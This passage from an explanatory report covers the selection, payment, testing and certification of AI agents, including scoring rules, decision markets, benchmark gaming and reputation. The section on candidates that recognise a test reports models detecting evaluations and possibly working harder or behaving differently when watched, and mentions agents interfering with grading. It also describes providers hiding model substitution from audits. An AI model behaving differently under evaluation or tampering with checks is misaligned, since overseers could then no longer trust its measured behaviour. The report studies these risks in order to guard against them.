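Porter and colleagues called this approach fault tolerant mechanism design, the title of their 2008 journal paper. They also proved impossibility theorems, so paying by result does not solve every version of the problem.

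### Observed costs and smaller stakes

*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) shows the value of paying after the work is done. It considers computers whose owners privately know how long each task would take, and a planner that wants the last task finished as early as possible. The paper proves that if payments depend only on reports, no truthful mechanism can guarantee finishing in less than twice the best possible time. If the planner can observe the actual running times before it pays, a truthful mechanism can achieve the best possible time. This mechanism pays each owner for the time their computer spent, plus a bonus that shrinks as the whole job takes longer.

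A computer's running time is better evidence of its ability than a single contract review is of a reviewer's. A computer can't run faster than its top speed, though it can run slower, but a poor reviewer can be right by luck. When results depend partly on luck, payment can therefore make honest reporting the best choice only on average.

Still, separating compensation from the bonus reduces the agents' risk. If the planner can verify an agent's costs, for instance from its bill for model use, it can refund them and cut the profits and losses in the table to a tenth. A then gains $2 from a correct review and loses $8 from a wrong one, for an average profit of $1. B still loses by lying, but only $1 on average. If costs are private, the planner can't shrink the stakes this way, because an agent could profit by overstating its costs.

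### Using other agents' opinions

An agent and its customer may disagree about what counts as success. In another of Ramchurn and colleagues' examples, a contractor called PoorRender honestly reports a high success rate because it thinks its images are good enough for a feature film, but the film company thinks they aren't. The researchers therefore have every agent report its opinion of itself and of every other agent. The company combines these opinions into a measure of trust, typically a weighted average.

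Asking rivals about each other tempts each to understate the other's chances, because doing so can lower its own fee. Suppose the planner averages A's and B's estimates of B's chances. If B truthfully says 60% and A says 20%, the planner will estimate 40%. B will then appear to yield $30 instead of $50, which lowers A's fee by $20. To prevent this, the planner must calculate A's fee without using A's opinion of B.

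Ramchurn and colleagues prove that their mechanisms are incentive compatible, pick the best allocation and leave no agent worse off on average for taking part. Their proof assumes that each agent takes the others' reported opinions as truthful when it works out its own chances. Their method also gets much slower as the market grows, taking minutes for six tasks and 50 agents but hours for eight tasks and 70 agents.

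Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, found that paying by result for jobs that need several agents is truthful if and only if the job's value is multilinear in the agents' chances of success. This means that if the other agents' chances stay fixed, each extra percentage point for one agent adds the same amount of value. A chain in which two agents must both succeed meets this condition, since its expected value is $100 × p₁ × p₂. The formula that combines opinions must also be multilinear, which allows a weighted average but rules out taking the higher of two opinions.

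The condition arises because an agent's average payment combines what it gets for success and for failure, weighted by its true chance of each. This average changes linearly with the chance of success, so it can't match a value that changes nonlinearly.

Truthful payment for a chain of agents can be very expensive. Suppose a review worth $100 needs two agents, each with a cost of $10, and neither can be replaced. If either is missing, there is no review and welfare is zero. VCG therefore pays each agent the value of the review minus the other's cost, which is $90, so the planner pays $180 for a correct review. This gives the agents good reason to be honest, but the lawyer would be better off not commissioning the review, because it costs $80 more than it is worth.

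### Paying for accurate forecasts

The planner sometimes needs an agent's actual chance of success, for instance to decide whether a check of its work is worth paying for. A proper scoring rule pays for a forecast in such a way that the forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. One such rule pays $1 minus the Brier score. For a forecast q and a result x, which is 1 or 0, the payment in dollars is

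1 − (x − q)²

If the agent believes its chance is p, its average payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q = p. An agent that believes its chance of success is 70% expects to earn 79 cents if it reports 70% and 75 cents if it reports 90%.

This works if the agent gets its payment whatever the planner does with the forecast, but it fails if the planner hires the candidate with the highest forecast and pays only that candidate's score. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of success, its rival has reported 60%, and the planner covers the winner's costs separately. If the candidate reports honestly, it loses the job and gets nothing, but if it reports 61%, it wins and can expect to earn 74 cents (1 − 0.25 − 0.11² ≈ 0.74). Even a report of 100% would earn it 50 cents on average.

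The planner can repair the rule with two deductions. It takes $1 off the score if the work fails, and it charges the winner r², where r is the best rival's forecast. The winner's average payment becomes

p² − r² − (q − p)²

The candidate with a 50% chance now expects to lose about 12 cents by saying 61%. A candidate with a 70% chance expects to gain 13 cents by saying 70% but only 9 cents by saying 90%. Unlike plain payment by result, this rule gives the winner a reason to state its exact chance. This holds if the candidates' costs are equal or the planner can verify and refund them.

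### When advice determines the decision

A planner could instead ask an adviser, such as an agent run by the registry, to forecast how well each candidate would do. But the planner learns the result only for the candidate it hires. Suppose the adviser believes A has a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance, and gets the Brier payment for whichever one the planner hires. If the adviser is honest, the planner hires A and the adviser expects 76 cents. If it says A's chance is 5%, the planner hires B and the adviser expects 91 cents. B's result is easier to predict than A's, so the adviser expects to earn more by recommending the worse agent.

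Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) proves that when the planner always picks the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule that treats forecasts of success and failure alike (a symmetric rule) gives a single adviser the right incentives. It also shows which smooth rules do give the right incentives and constructs one. The $1 deduction for failure works here too, because an honest adviser then expects to earn p² for the candidate the planner hires, which is 36 cents for A and 1 cent for B.

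The problem returns when advisers are paid for improving on each other's forecasts. Suppose the current forecasts are 60% for A, which is correct, and 30% for B, but a new adviser knows that B's true chance is 50%. If it says so, the planner still hires A, nobody finds out how B would have done, and the adviser earns nothing. If it says 61%, the planner hires B and the adviser earns 0.20² − 0.11² ≈ 0.028 on average, or nearly 3 cents. Othman and Sandholm proved that in such a market, an adviser can always profit from exaggerating the chances of a worse option.

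Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder showed how to remove that temptation in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The planner must give every option some chance of being chosen, and divide the adviser's payment by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the planner hires the candidate with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest adviser is then paid for correcting B's forecast only one time in 20, but gets 20 times as much. The correction earns 4 cents on average, while saying 61% still earns less than 3 cents.

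In return, the lawyer must sometimes accept the agent that looks worse, and the planner must sometimes make very large payments. Chen and colleagues proved that advisers have a strict incentive to forecast every option honestly only if the choice is random. They later showed that a planner can always take the best option if it asks just one expert for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts.

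These results all assume that the adviser doesn't care which candidate wins. In the example, honesty is worth only 1.2 cents more to the adviser than lying, while the lie raises B's chance of being hired from 5% to 95%. A commission of 1.4 cents from B's provider would be enough to make the adviser lie. The planner can scale up its payments to prevent this, but it has to know roughly how much the adviser could gain elsewhere.

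### Forecasting contests

If a planner chooses its adviser by holding a contest for the best forecaster, this also distorts the forecasts. Suppose two agents forecast whether a review will be correct, and the better score wins. One believes the chance is 70% and expects its rival to say 80%. If it says 70%, it wins only if the review is wrong, which it thinks has a 30% chance. Saying 81% instead raises its estimated chance of winning to 70%, because it then wins if the review is correct.

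Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues proposed a lottery to solve this in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). A forecaster's chance of winning rises with the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. With two forecasters and Brier scores between 0 and 1, the first forecaster's chance is ½ + ½(S₁ − S₂). The agent in the example expects to win 50.5% of the time if it reports honestly and 49.9% if it reports 81%.

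A lottery on one event is fair but barely distinguishes good forecasters from bad. The researchers therefore designed a contest with a separate lottery for each event, in which the forecaster that wins the most lotteries takes the prize. They proved that the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Honest reporting remains a forecaster's best strategy as long as learning about one event doesn't change its beliefs about the others. Contract reviews may not meet that condition, since an agent that finds one amended contract unexpectedly hard should expect the next to be hard too.

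### What payment by result requires

The planner needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. In the example with A and B, suppose a check misses a share m of wrong reviews. B then appears to succeed in 60% + 40% × m of its reviews, and its average profit from claiming 95% is −$10 + $40 × m, so lying is profitable when the check misses more than a quarter of B's mistakes. The rule also rewards reviews for passing the check, whether or not they are correct, so it favours agents whose mistakes are hard to notice.

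The planner has its own reason to misreport the result. When A writes a correct review, the lawyer keeps something worth $100 and pays $50. If the planner falsely called the review wrong, the lawyer would still keep it but would collect $50 from A instead of paying $50. The lie would leave the lawyer $100 better off, so someone who gains nothing from either answer should judge whether the review succeeded. Ramchurn and colleagues avoid this problem in the basic model by assuming that everyone observes the same result.

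Agents that fail must be able to pay the penalty. Suppose B has no money, so the planner can refuse to pay it but can't collect the $60. B then gets $40 for a correct review and nothing for a wrong one. If it claims 95%, it earns $14 on average after costs. The planner could require a deposit before the work starts, and in this example any deposit above $35 makes the lie unprofitable. It could instead give every candidate $60 for entering and deduct any penalty from the winner's $60. This would preserve the incentives, but it would attract candidates that want only the entry payment, including providers that enter under many names.

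Colluding bidders can take the planner's whole gain. A pays the $50 fee only because B is available. If B agrees to stay out, the fee drops to zero and A's average profit rises from $10 to $60, which it can share with B. The lawyer's gain falls from $50 to nothing. The planner can limit the damage by setting a minimum fee, based on what the review would be worth if the lawyer had it done some other way. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), who propose *COALESCE*, a system for outsourcing between agents, note that VCG is vulnerable to collusion and may need a subsidy.

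Even a perfect payment rule only gets candidates to report what they believe, which may be wrong. If B sincerely but mistakenly believed that it was right 95% of the time, it would say so, win the work and lose $10 per job. Those losses might lead it to lower its estimate, but some models keep taking unprofitable work, as GPT-4.1 did when Barkan and colleagues offered it contracts.

Competition makes honest errors worse, because the most overconfident candidate tends to win. Suppose ten agents have the same costs and are all right 70% of the time, but their honest estimates of their own accuracy follow a bell curve around 70%, with a standard deviation of ten points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 85% and the second highest about 80%. The winner pays a fee based on the 80% but succeeds 70% of the time, so it loses about $10 per job on a review worth $100. The planner does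 no better than if it had chosen an agent at random.

### Do language models respond to these incentives?

The theory assumes that participants know which report serves them best, but people often don't. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models do better. It used procedures that match two groups, such as job seekers and companies, without payment. In each trial, five agents who knew everyone's true preferences ranked five possible partners, and software then matched them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the agents, with 100 trials for each combination of model, procedure, scenario and set of preferences.

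Under deferred acceptance, each job seeker applies to companies in order of preference, and a company keeps its best applicant only until a better one comes along. A job seeker can't gain by misreporting its preferences. An adjusted version gives job seekers better results, but they can sometimes gain by lying. In random serial dictatorship, agents take turns in a random order, each picking from what is left, so honesty is clearly best. The table compares how often models and people reported their true preferences.

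| Procedure | Can lying pay? | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments. Hoshino and colleagues reused the human study's instructions and kinds of preferences for the two versions of deferred acceptance, so those comparisons are better controlled than the one for random serial dictatorship.

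The models also often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, and those that did tended to get better partners. This mechanism makes a company's first acceptance final, so a job seeker rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already full. A badly designed payment rule could therefore do more harm with language models than with people, since the models may be quicker to exploit it.

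The models' honesty didn't always match the theory. In top trading cycles, where participants in effect swap their priorities with each other, lying can't benefit them, but Gemini usually told the truth only 70% to 90% of the time. It was more truthful under adjusted deferred acceptance, where lying can sometimes benefit participants. GPT-5.2 told the truth less often under several procedures when the prompt described a job market instead of a school or nursery. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes named the procedure or its best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. They may have remembered textbook advice, which would help less with a payment rule that nobody has written about.

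Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a VCG auction for a single item, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Three bidders had private values such as 40, 65 and 90. In 30 trials with each of two Llama models, the bidder with the highest value won every time. The winning bid equalled the bidder's true value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, whose bids ranged from 75 to 100.

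The researchers conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty depends on the model behind the agent. The 30 to 1 gap is less serious than it looks. A bidder with a value of 90 whose closest rival bids 65 wins and pays 65 whether it bids 75, 90 or 100, so the smaller model's errors did not change what it paid. Anyone who checked only whether the right bidder won would have missed the difference between the models. If the rival had bid 80, however, a bid of 75 would have lost.

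Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task that is closer to hiring, in which three agents with private costs had to divide five jobs among themselves. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded. All three agents had to agree on exactly the same division within six rounds, and a coding error gave every group the same strict message format. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the difficulty of reaching agreement than about honesty.

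In both studies, the agents knew their own preferences or values for certain. Porter and colleagues designed their rule for agents that are unsure of their ability and owe money if they fail, and neither study tested such agents.

### Incentive schemes for agent networks

Several proposals add incentives to networks of language-model agents. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Agents declare their skills when they register. The system assigns each task using a score that rises with skill match and reputation and falls with workload. After each job, it updates the agent's reputation and skill ratings based on how well the work went.

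Qi and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to overstate their skills, because the formula for an agent's gain subtracts a penalty for each required skill it lacks. But the formula takes those skills from the agent's own profile, which starts as a self-assessment. Suppose a task needs three skills and an agent has one. If the agent is honest, the formula subtracts the penalty twice. If it falsely declares the other two skills, it avoids the penalty and is more likely to get the task. Only later updates to the profile could make the lie unprofitable, and that depends on how quickly they take effect and how much the agent earns before then.

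The researchers simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds, with five household tasks per round. The success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last, while the share of available tasks that agents bid for fell from 92% to 55%. But the simulation calculated each agent's chance of success from its declared skills, so falsely declaring a skill would have raised an agent's chance of success. Reputation scores also varied little between agents. All 20 started at 0.5 and finished between 0.43 and 0.56. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed cooperative agents. Their results therefore can't show that the scheme makes agents honest.

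*COALESCE* addresses a different decision, whether an agent should do a task itself or pay another agent to do it. It compares the agent's own cost of doing the work with each contractor's price, reliability, speed and security. Bhatt and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 41.8% over 239 simulation runs. In a test with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as contractors, they report a 20.3% reduction over 240 tasks, but that test had only 28 confirmed calls to the models.

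The 20.3% reduction depended on occasionally hiring a contractor at random. Without random hiring, the reduction was 1.9%, in a smaller run of 35 tasks. Random hiring could help a planner discover good agents that its usual criteria exclude, and Chen and colleagues' payment rule also requires it. But the reported prices make the savings hard to explain. Doing a task locally cost $0.00002, while the cheapest contractor charged $0.80, 40,000 times as much. The paper also reports savings of up to 344.4% on single tasks, although savings can't exceed 100% of the original cost.

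Bhatt and colleagues assume in their simulation that contractors are reliable and report their abilities honestly, and they leave designing incentives for honesty to future work. A small change would let researchers test honesty in either simulation. They would give each agent a true set of skills that determines its results and a separate declared set that it can choose. They could then let agents pick whichever declaration earns them the most, and see which payment rules lead them to pick the true one.

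## Testing and certifying candidates

Paying by result works only if somebody can tell good work from bad, and it doesn't protect the lawyer until a review has already gone wrong. A selector can get evidence earlier by testing candidates before hiring them, and can keep gathering more by checking finished work.

### What each kind of check costs

The planner could send a candidate an old contract that two lawyers have already summarised and compare its summary with theirs, a test Mittal calls a challenge. The planner could also start the agent on real but unimportant work, check a sample of what a hired agent produces, look up published benchmark scores, or ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement by a third party about how the agent did on a test.

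| Check | Who bears the cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a known answer | The principal, for preparing, running and grading it | Covers only the kinds of task in the test |
| Trial work | The principal, in fees and in any mistakes | Slow, and somebody still has to grade it |
| Spot checks of finished work | The principal, for as long as the agent works | Misses mistakes outside the sample |
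| Published benchmark | The benchmark's makers and the providers | Seldom matches the principal's own work |
| Attestation | Usually the provider, which recovers it in fees | Only as good as the certifier |

Grading is often the largest expense, especially where software can't check the answers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-stakes work, the cost of monitoring an AI agent could make a human the cheaper choice.

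Spot checks help most in chains of agents. In Mittal's model, a check that catches a share v of an agent's mistakes raises the agent's reliability from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v), provided somebody fixes the mistakes it catches. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and checks catch half of their mistakes, the chain's reliability rises from 0.85³ ≈ 61% to 0.925³ ≈ 79%.

### How many tasks to set

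Suppose a candidate is right with probability p on each test task, independently of the others, and must get at least m out of n right. Its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. The table uses Mittal's two kinds of agent, a good one that is right 92% of the time and a poor one that is right 55% of the time.

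| Pass mark | Good agent passes | Poor agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 95% | 26% |
| 7 of 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 8 of 10 | 96% | 10% |
| 9 of 10 | 81% | 2% |
| 10 of 10 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 16 of 20 | 98% | 2% |
| 32 of 40 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

Raising the pass mark keeps out more poor agents but also rejects more good ones. Demanding a perfect score turns away more than half of the good agents. Adding tasks while keeping the pass mark at 80% reduces both kinds of error, but each task costs money.

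The reliability of a pass also depends on the share of candidates that are good. If half are good, a candidate that passes the 8-of-10 test has a 91% chance of being good. If only one in ten is good, the chance falls to 52%, because many more poor agents can pass by luck. An open registry full of agents that overstate their abilities therefore needs a harder test than a company's own catalogue.

Real agents also come in more than two grades. An agent that is right 85% of the time passes the 8-of-10 test 82% of the time. The planner would need about 220 tasks to distinguish it from one that is right 92% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Rare, ruinous mistakes are even harder to find. If an agent makes one in 1 out of 100 contracts, the planner would have to check about 300 contracts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

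### When a test costs more than a bad hire

Suppose each test task costs $5, including the agent's fee and the grading, and the planner gives the 8-of-10 test to one candidate after another until one passes. If half of the candidates are good, the planner tests 1.9 candidates on average and spends about $94. The agent it hires will be right 88.5% of the time on average, compared with 73.5% for one picked at random, so testing prevents 15 mistakes per 100 reviews.

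The test pays for itself after seven reviews if a mistake costs the lawyer $100, and after 32 if a mistake costs $20. For a single contract, the test is worth buying only if a mistake would cost more than about $630.

The planner can save money by stopping a test once its outcome is certain, at the third mistake or the eighth correct answer. A poor agent then attempts 6.3 tasks on average and a good one 8.6. The expected bill falls from $94 to $70, and the error rates stay the same.

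Sharing a test among customers saves far more. At the same price per task, a certifier could run the 220 tasks needed to tell 92% from 85% for $1,100, or $1.10 for each of 1,000 customers. Few of those customers would pay for such a long test themselves.

### Tasks unlike the real work

A test can accurately measure an agent's skill at the wrong tasks. The agents in the calibration example got 80% of short contracts right, 50% of long ones and 20% of heavily amended ones. One of these agents passes the 8-of-10 test 68% of the time if the planner uses only short contracts, but 5% of the time if the planner draws the contracts at random from an even mix of the three kinds.

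Easier tests can also hide differences between models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that one reseller seemed to be supplying in its place. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. On competition mathematics, the scores were 14.4% and 3.3%. A buyer who tested only with the science questions would hardly have noticed the difference.

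The best remedy is to sample test tasks from the principal's own past work, with extra weight on the kinds where mistakes do the most harm. Because this uses confidential material, the planner may have to change names and figures first, and it must make sure that the changes don't alter the right answer.

### Leaderboards and selective reporting

Published rankings are free to use, but providers have a strong interest in the results. Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, held between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the period before it released Llama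 4.

To see how much luck could add to a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 20 identical copies would therefore beat their average by about 20 points through luck. Singh and colleagues also simulated testing 20 versions that differed in quality, which raised the best score by about 50 points. Some of that gain comes from finding a better model.

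Providers that take part in more contests also collect more of the users' prompts. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. A model trained on users' questions may serve those users better, so this isn't exactly cheating, but the lawyer can learn very little from the higher win rate about how well the model handles contracts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model does long, consequential work.

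Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their main proposals would help any registry that publishes scores. Under these proposals, providers could not withdraw a score after submitting a model, and each could test only a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. A selector could then see how many attempts a provider made to get a good result.

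### Candidates that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from a real job could work harder on the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use, using the questions that worked best for each model. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that 37 open models could also recognise tests.

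GPT-5.4 almost always labeled tasks from two benchmarks of realistic work as having a practical motivation, but when asked about their origin, it usually labeled the same tasks as part of a test. A planner may therefore make a task look useful and still fail to hide that it is a test.

Li and colleagues told the models to look for tests, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. They didn't measure whether models act on what they notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other researchers' findings that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. But it also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.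 So far, signs that a candidate recognises a test are a reason to treat its scores with caution, but they don't prove that the scores are inflated.

To check whether an agent works differently when it knows it is being tested, the planner can announce some tests and mix others in with ordinary paid work. If the agent gets 92 of 100 announced contracts right but only 80 of 100 similar unannounced ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. An agent might also interfere with the test, so it should not have access to the answers or the grading software.

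### A different model after the test

A pass applies only to the system that was tested, and the provider can replace that system the next day. Zhang and colleagues studied resellers that offer cheap, unofficial access to well-known models. They found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used, and tested eight models at each of three popular services. To identify each model, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match those of the advertised model.

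Some of the eleven don't look like fraud. In four cases the answers matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. That substitution probably wouldn't save the reseller money, so these results may be errors in the method. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutes. These resellers are also an unusually disreputable part of the market, so the figures don't show how often ordinary providers swap models.

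A candidate's work needs testing even after its model has been identified. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions right through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The identity check still matched the answers from all three resellers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that check alone would have missed the problem, whatever the cause.

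Bad settings are one possible cause. Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong settings for how the model picks its next word. The company now publishes tests that hosts can run, including one that requires very long answers because short ones hide some faults. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so it suits a host or a certifier better than a customer with one contract.

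*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses two good ways for a provider to hide that it has substituted a different model. The provider can use the substitute for only some requests, or it can recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. In the paper's experiments, when a compressed version of a model wrote a fifth of the answers, a standard statistical comparison of texts did no better than chance at detecting the substitution.

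*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for catching partial substitution. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model, so the method works only for models that anyone can download. For each token t in an answer, the copy gives the token's surprisal sₜ, which is higher for less expected tokens. It also gives the average surprisal Hₜ and the variance σₜ² that the model's own choices would have at that point. The answer's score is

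z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Answers from the genuine model tend to score near zero, while another model's answers often score much higher. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more of them than the genuine model would produce under a range of ordinary settings.

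With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. The method did worst on the previous release of a Qwen model, served by its developer and used with ordinary settings. It never caught that substitute when 10% of the answers were substituted and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%, so a provider could quietly keep customers on an older version without being noticed.

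A planner that hires an agent through A2A has no named model to compare it against, but it can still watch for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. The checks cost $0.14 per endpoint per year, but they require the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which many providers withhold. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only text, which finds prompts whose answers change noticeably after a tiny change to the model, then sends those prompts repeatedly. Both methods monitor models alone, and an agent's tools and instructions could make its answers vary for other reasons, so the planner should treat an alarm as a reason to retest the agent's work rather than as grounds for an accusation.

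Cai and colleagues favour a hardware solution: the provider runs the model inside a sealed part of the processor that can prove what software is running. In their test, this cut total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. The customer has to trust the maker of the processor, and the provider has to agree to use the hardware. The proof shows only which model is running, so it can't replace a test of whether the model reviews contracts well.

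### Graders that favour their own work

Language models often grade tests because human graders are slow and expensive. Lenient grading undermines even a well-designed test. If a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers, an agent that is right 55% of the time appears to be right 68.5% of the time (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.3). Its chance of passing the 8-of-10 test rises from 10% to 34%.

A grader that is lenient only with its own model family would also change which agent wins. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 graders on questions with objective answers, such as whether a program would pass a particular check. When GPT-5 graded programs, it wrongly passed its own failures at about 20 times the rate it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, though both rates were small because 97% of its verdicts were correct. On subjective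 criteria for medical advice, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points, which could decide a close contest. But some graders, including both Llama models, were harder on their own medical answers than on other models'.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute much of this apparent self-preference to question difficulty, because a model tends to grade badly on the same hard questions it gets wrong. To test this, they replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared the votes. Uncertainty on hard questions explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference in their tests remained after they allowed for difficulty, so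 a smaller bias probably exists.

The same precautions help in either case. The planner should use software to check whatever software can check. It should also grade each answer separately, since Pombal and colleagues found the most bias when graders compared two answers side by side. They also found that a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. If the cause is the difficulty of the contracts rather than bias, however, the graders may all struggle with the same ones, so a lawyer should still mark a few of the hardest.

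### Who checks the certifier

An attestation saves each selector from running its own test, but the selector must trust the certifier. If providers pay for attestations, a certifier that passes more agents will attract more customers. Mittal compares the problem to that of trusting the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Attackers have compromised some of those companies.

Mittal's first remedy is for certifiers to run a public benchmark and sign a complete record of the questions and answers, which anyone could check by repeating the test. Certifiers would also enter each attestation in a public log that nobody can edit, as website certifiers have done under a scheme called Certificate Transparency. A dishonest certifier could still lie, but both steps would make the lie easier to discover.

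Repeating a test doesn't always give the same result, though. If an agent is right 92% of the time, its scores on two honest runs of 100 tasks can differ by seven points through chance. By repeating the test, an auditor could expose a certifier that turned 55% into 92%, but not one that turned 88% into 92%. Publishing the questions also lets providers prepare for them. A certifier could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions afterwards, which would prove that it hadn't changed them. It would then need new questions for every round, which would raise its prices.

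Mittal also suggests that certifiers put up a bond, which they would lose to a harmed customer if an audit exposed an inflated result. The bond has to be large if audits are rare. Suppose a poor agent gains $37 on each of 1,000 jobs by passing for a good one. Its provider could offer the certifier a bribe of up to $37,000. If auditors repeat one test in ten and always detect fraud in the tests they repeat, the bond must exceed $370,000 to make every such bribe unprofitable for the certifier. Small certifiers couldn't afford that, so large bonds would leave the business to a few big companies.

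Selectors can also compare a certifier's figures with the results they get. If agents with certified rates of 92% are right only 75% of the time on the lawyer's contracts, the planner should discount that certifier's next attestation. This is the most dependable of Mittal's safeguards, because it relies on no other authority. However, it is slow for a lawyer with few contracts, and a provider and a certifier can profit from colluding until enough customers notice. Mittal also proposes that attestations expire after a set time, such as 30 days, and whenever the provider declares a new version. A provider could swap the model without declaring it, so the certifier would have to watch for changes itself.

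These safeguards catch invented results more easily than a biased choice of questions. A certifier that tests only short contracts can publish every answer and still mislead a lawyer whose contracts are long. If no one can repeat the test, for example because it used a client's private files, the selector again has to take the certifier's word. Mittal therefore treats attestations as a way to save money and never as the only evidence. A planner that trusts no certifier can still set its own ten tasks, at the prices worked out above.

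## Track records and reputation

A planner that hires the same agent every week builds up a record of the agent's results on the lawyer's own contracts, and it doesn't have to buy that evidence from a certifier. The planner also gains some power over the agent, because it can stop hiring the agent if it finds out that the agent lied.

### When future work outweighs one lie

Suppose an agent makes a profit of π on each honest job, and each job leads to another with probability δ. After today's job, it can expect δ/(1 − δ) more. A lie brings in an extra g once. The planner notices the lie with probability d, and if it does, it never hires the agent again. Honesty pays if

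d × π × δ / (1 − δ) > g

Suppose the agent makes $10 on each review and could make an extra $37 by passing off a poor review as a good one. If the chance of another job is always 90%, the agent expects nine more jobs, worth $90 in total, so it would lose more than it gained from a lie that the planner is sure to notice. If the chance is 75%, it expects only three more jobs, worth $30 in total, and the same lie is profitable. Lying is also slightly profitable at 90% if the planner notices only 40% of lies, because the expected loss is then $36.

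A lawyer who needs an agent for only one contract has no future work to withhold from it. But if customers share their records, the agent can lose work from all of them after one bad result. Shared records also help when an agent is sincerely overconfident. It may go on promising too much, but selectors can see how often it fails.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a good record also makes cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more to an agent that has one. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money for a 5% fee and could steal 80% of it. It would make $800 by cheating and $50 by working honestly. If starting again under a new name costs $100, cheating leaves the agent $650 better off, not counting the future business it loses. A $650 deposit, forfeited if the agent cheats, would cancel that gain. The deposit can be smaller if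 the agent has future business to lose, but any deposit ties up money and so makes honest work less profitable.

### Turning results into a score

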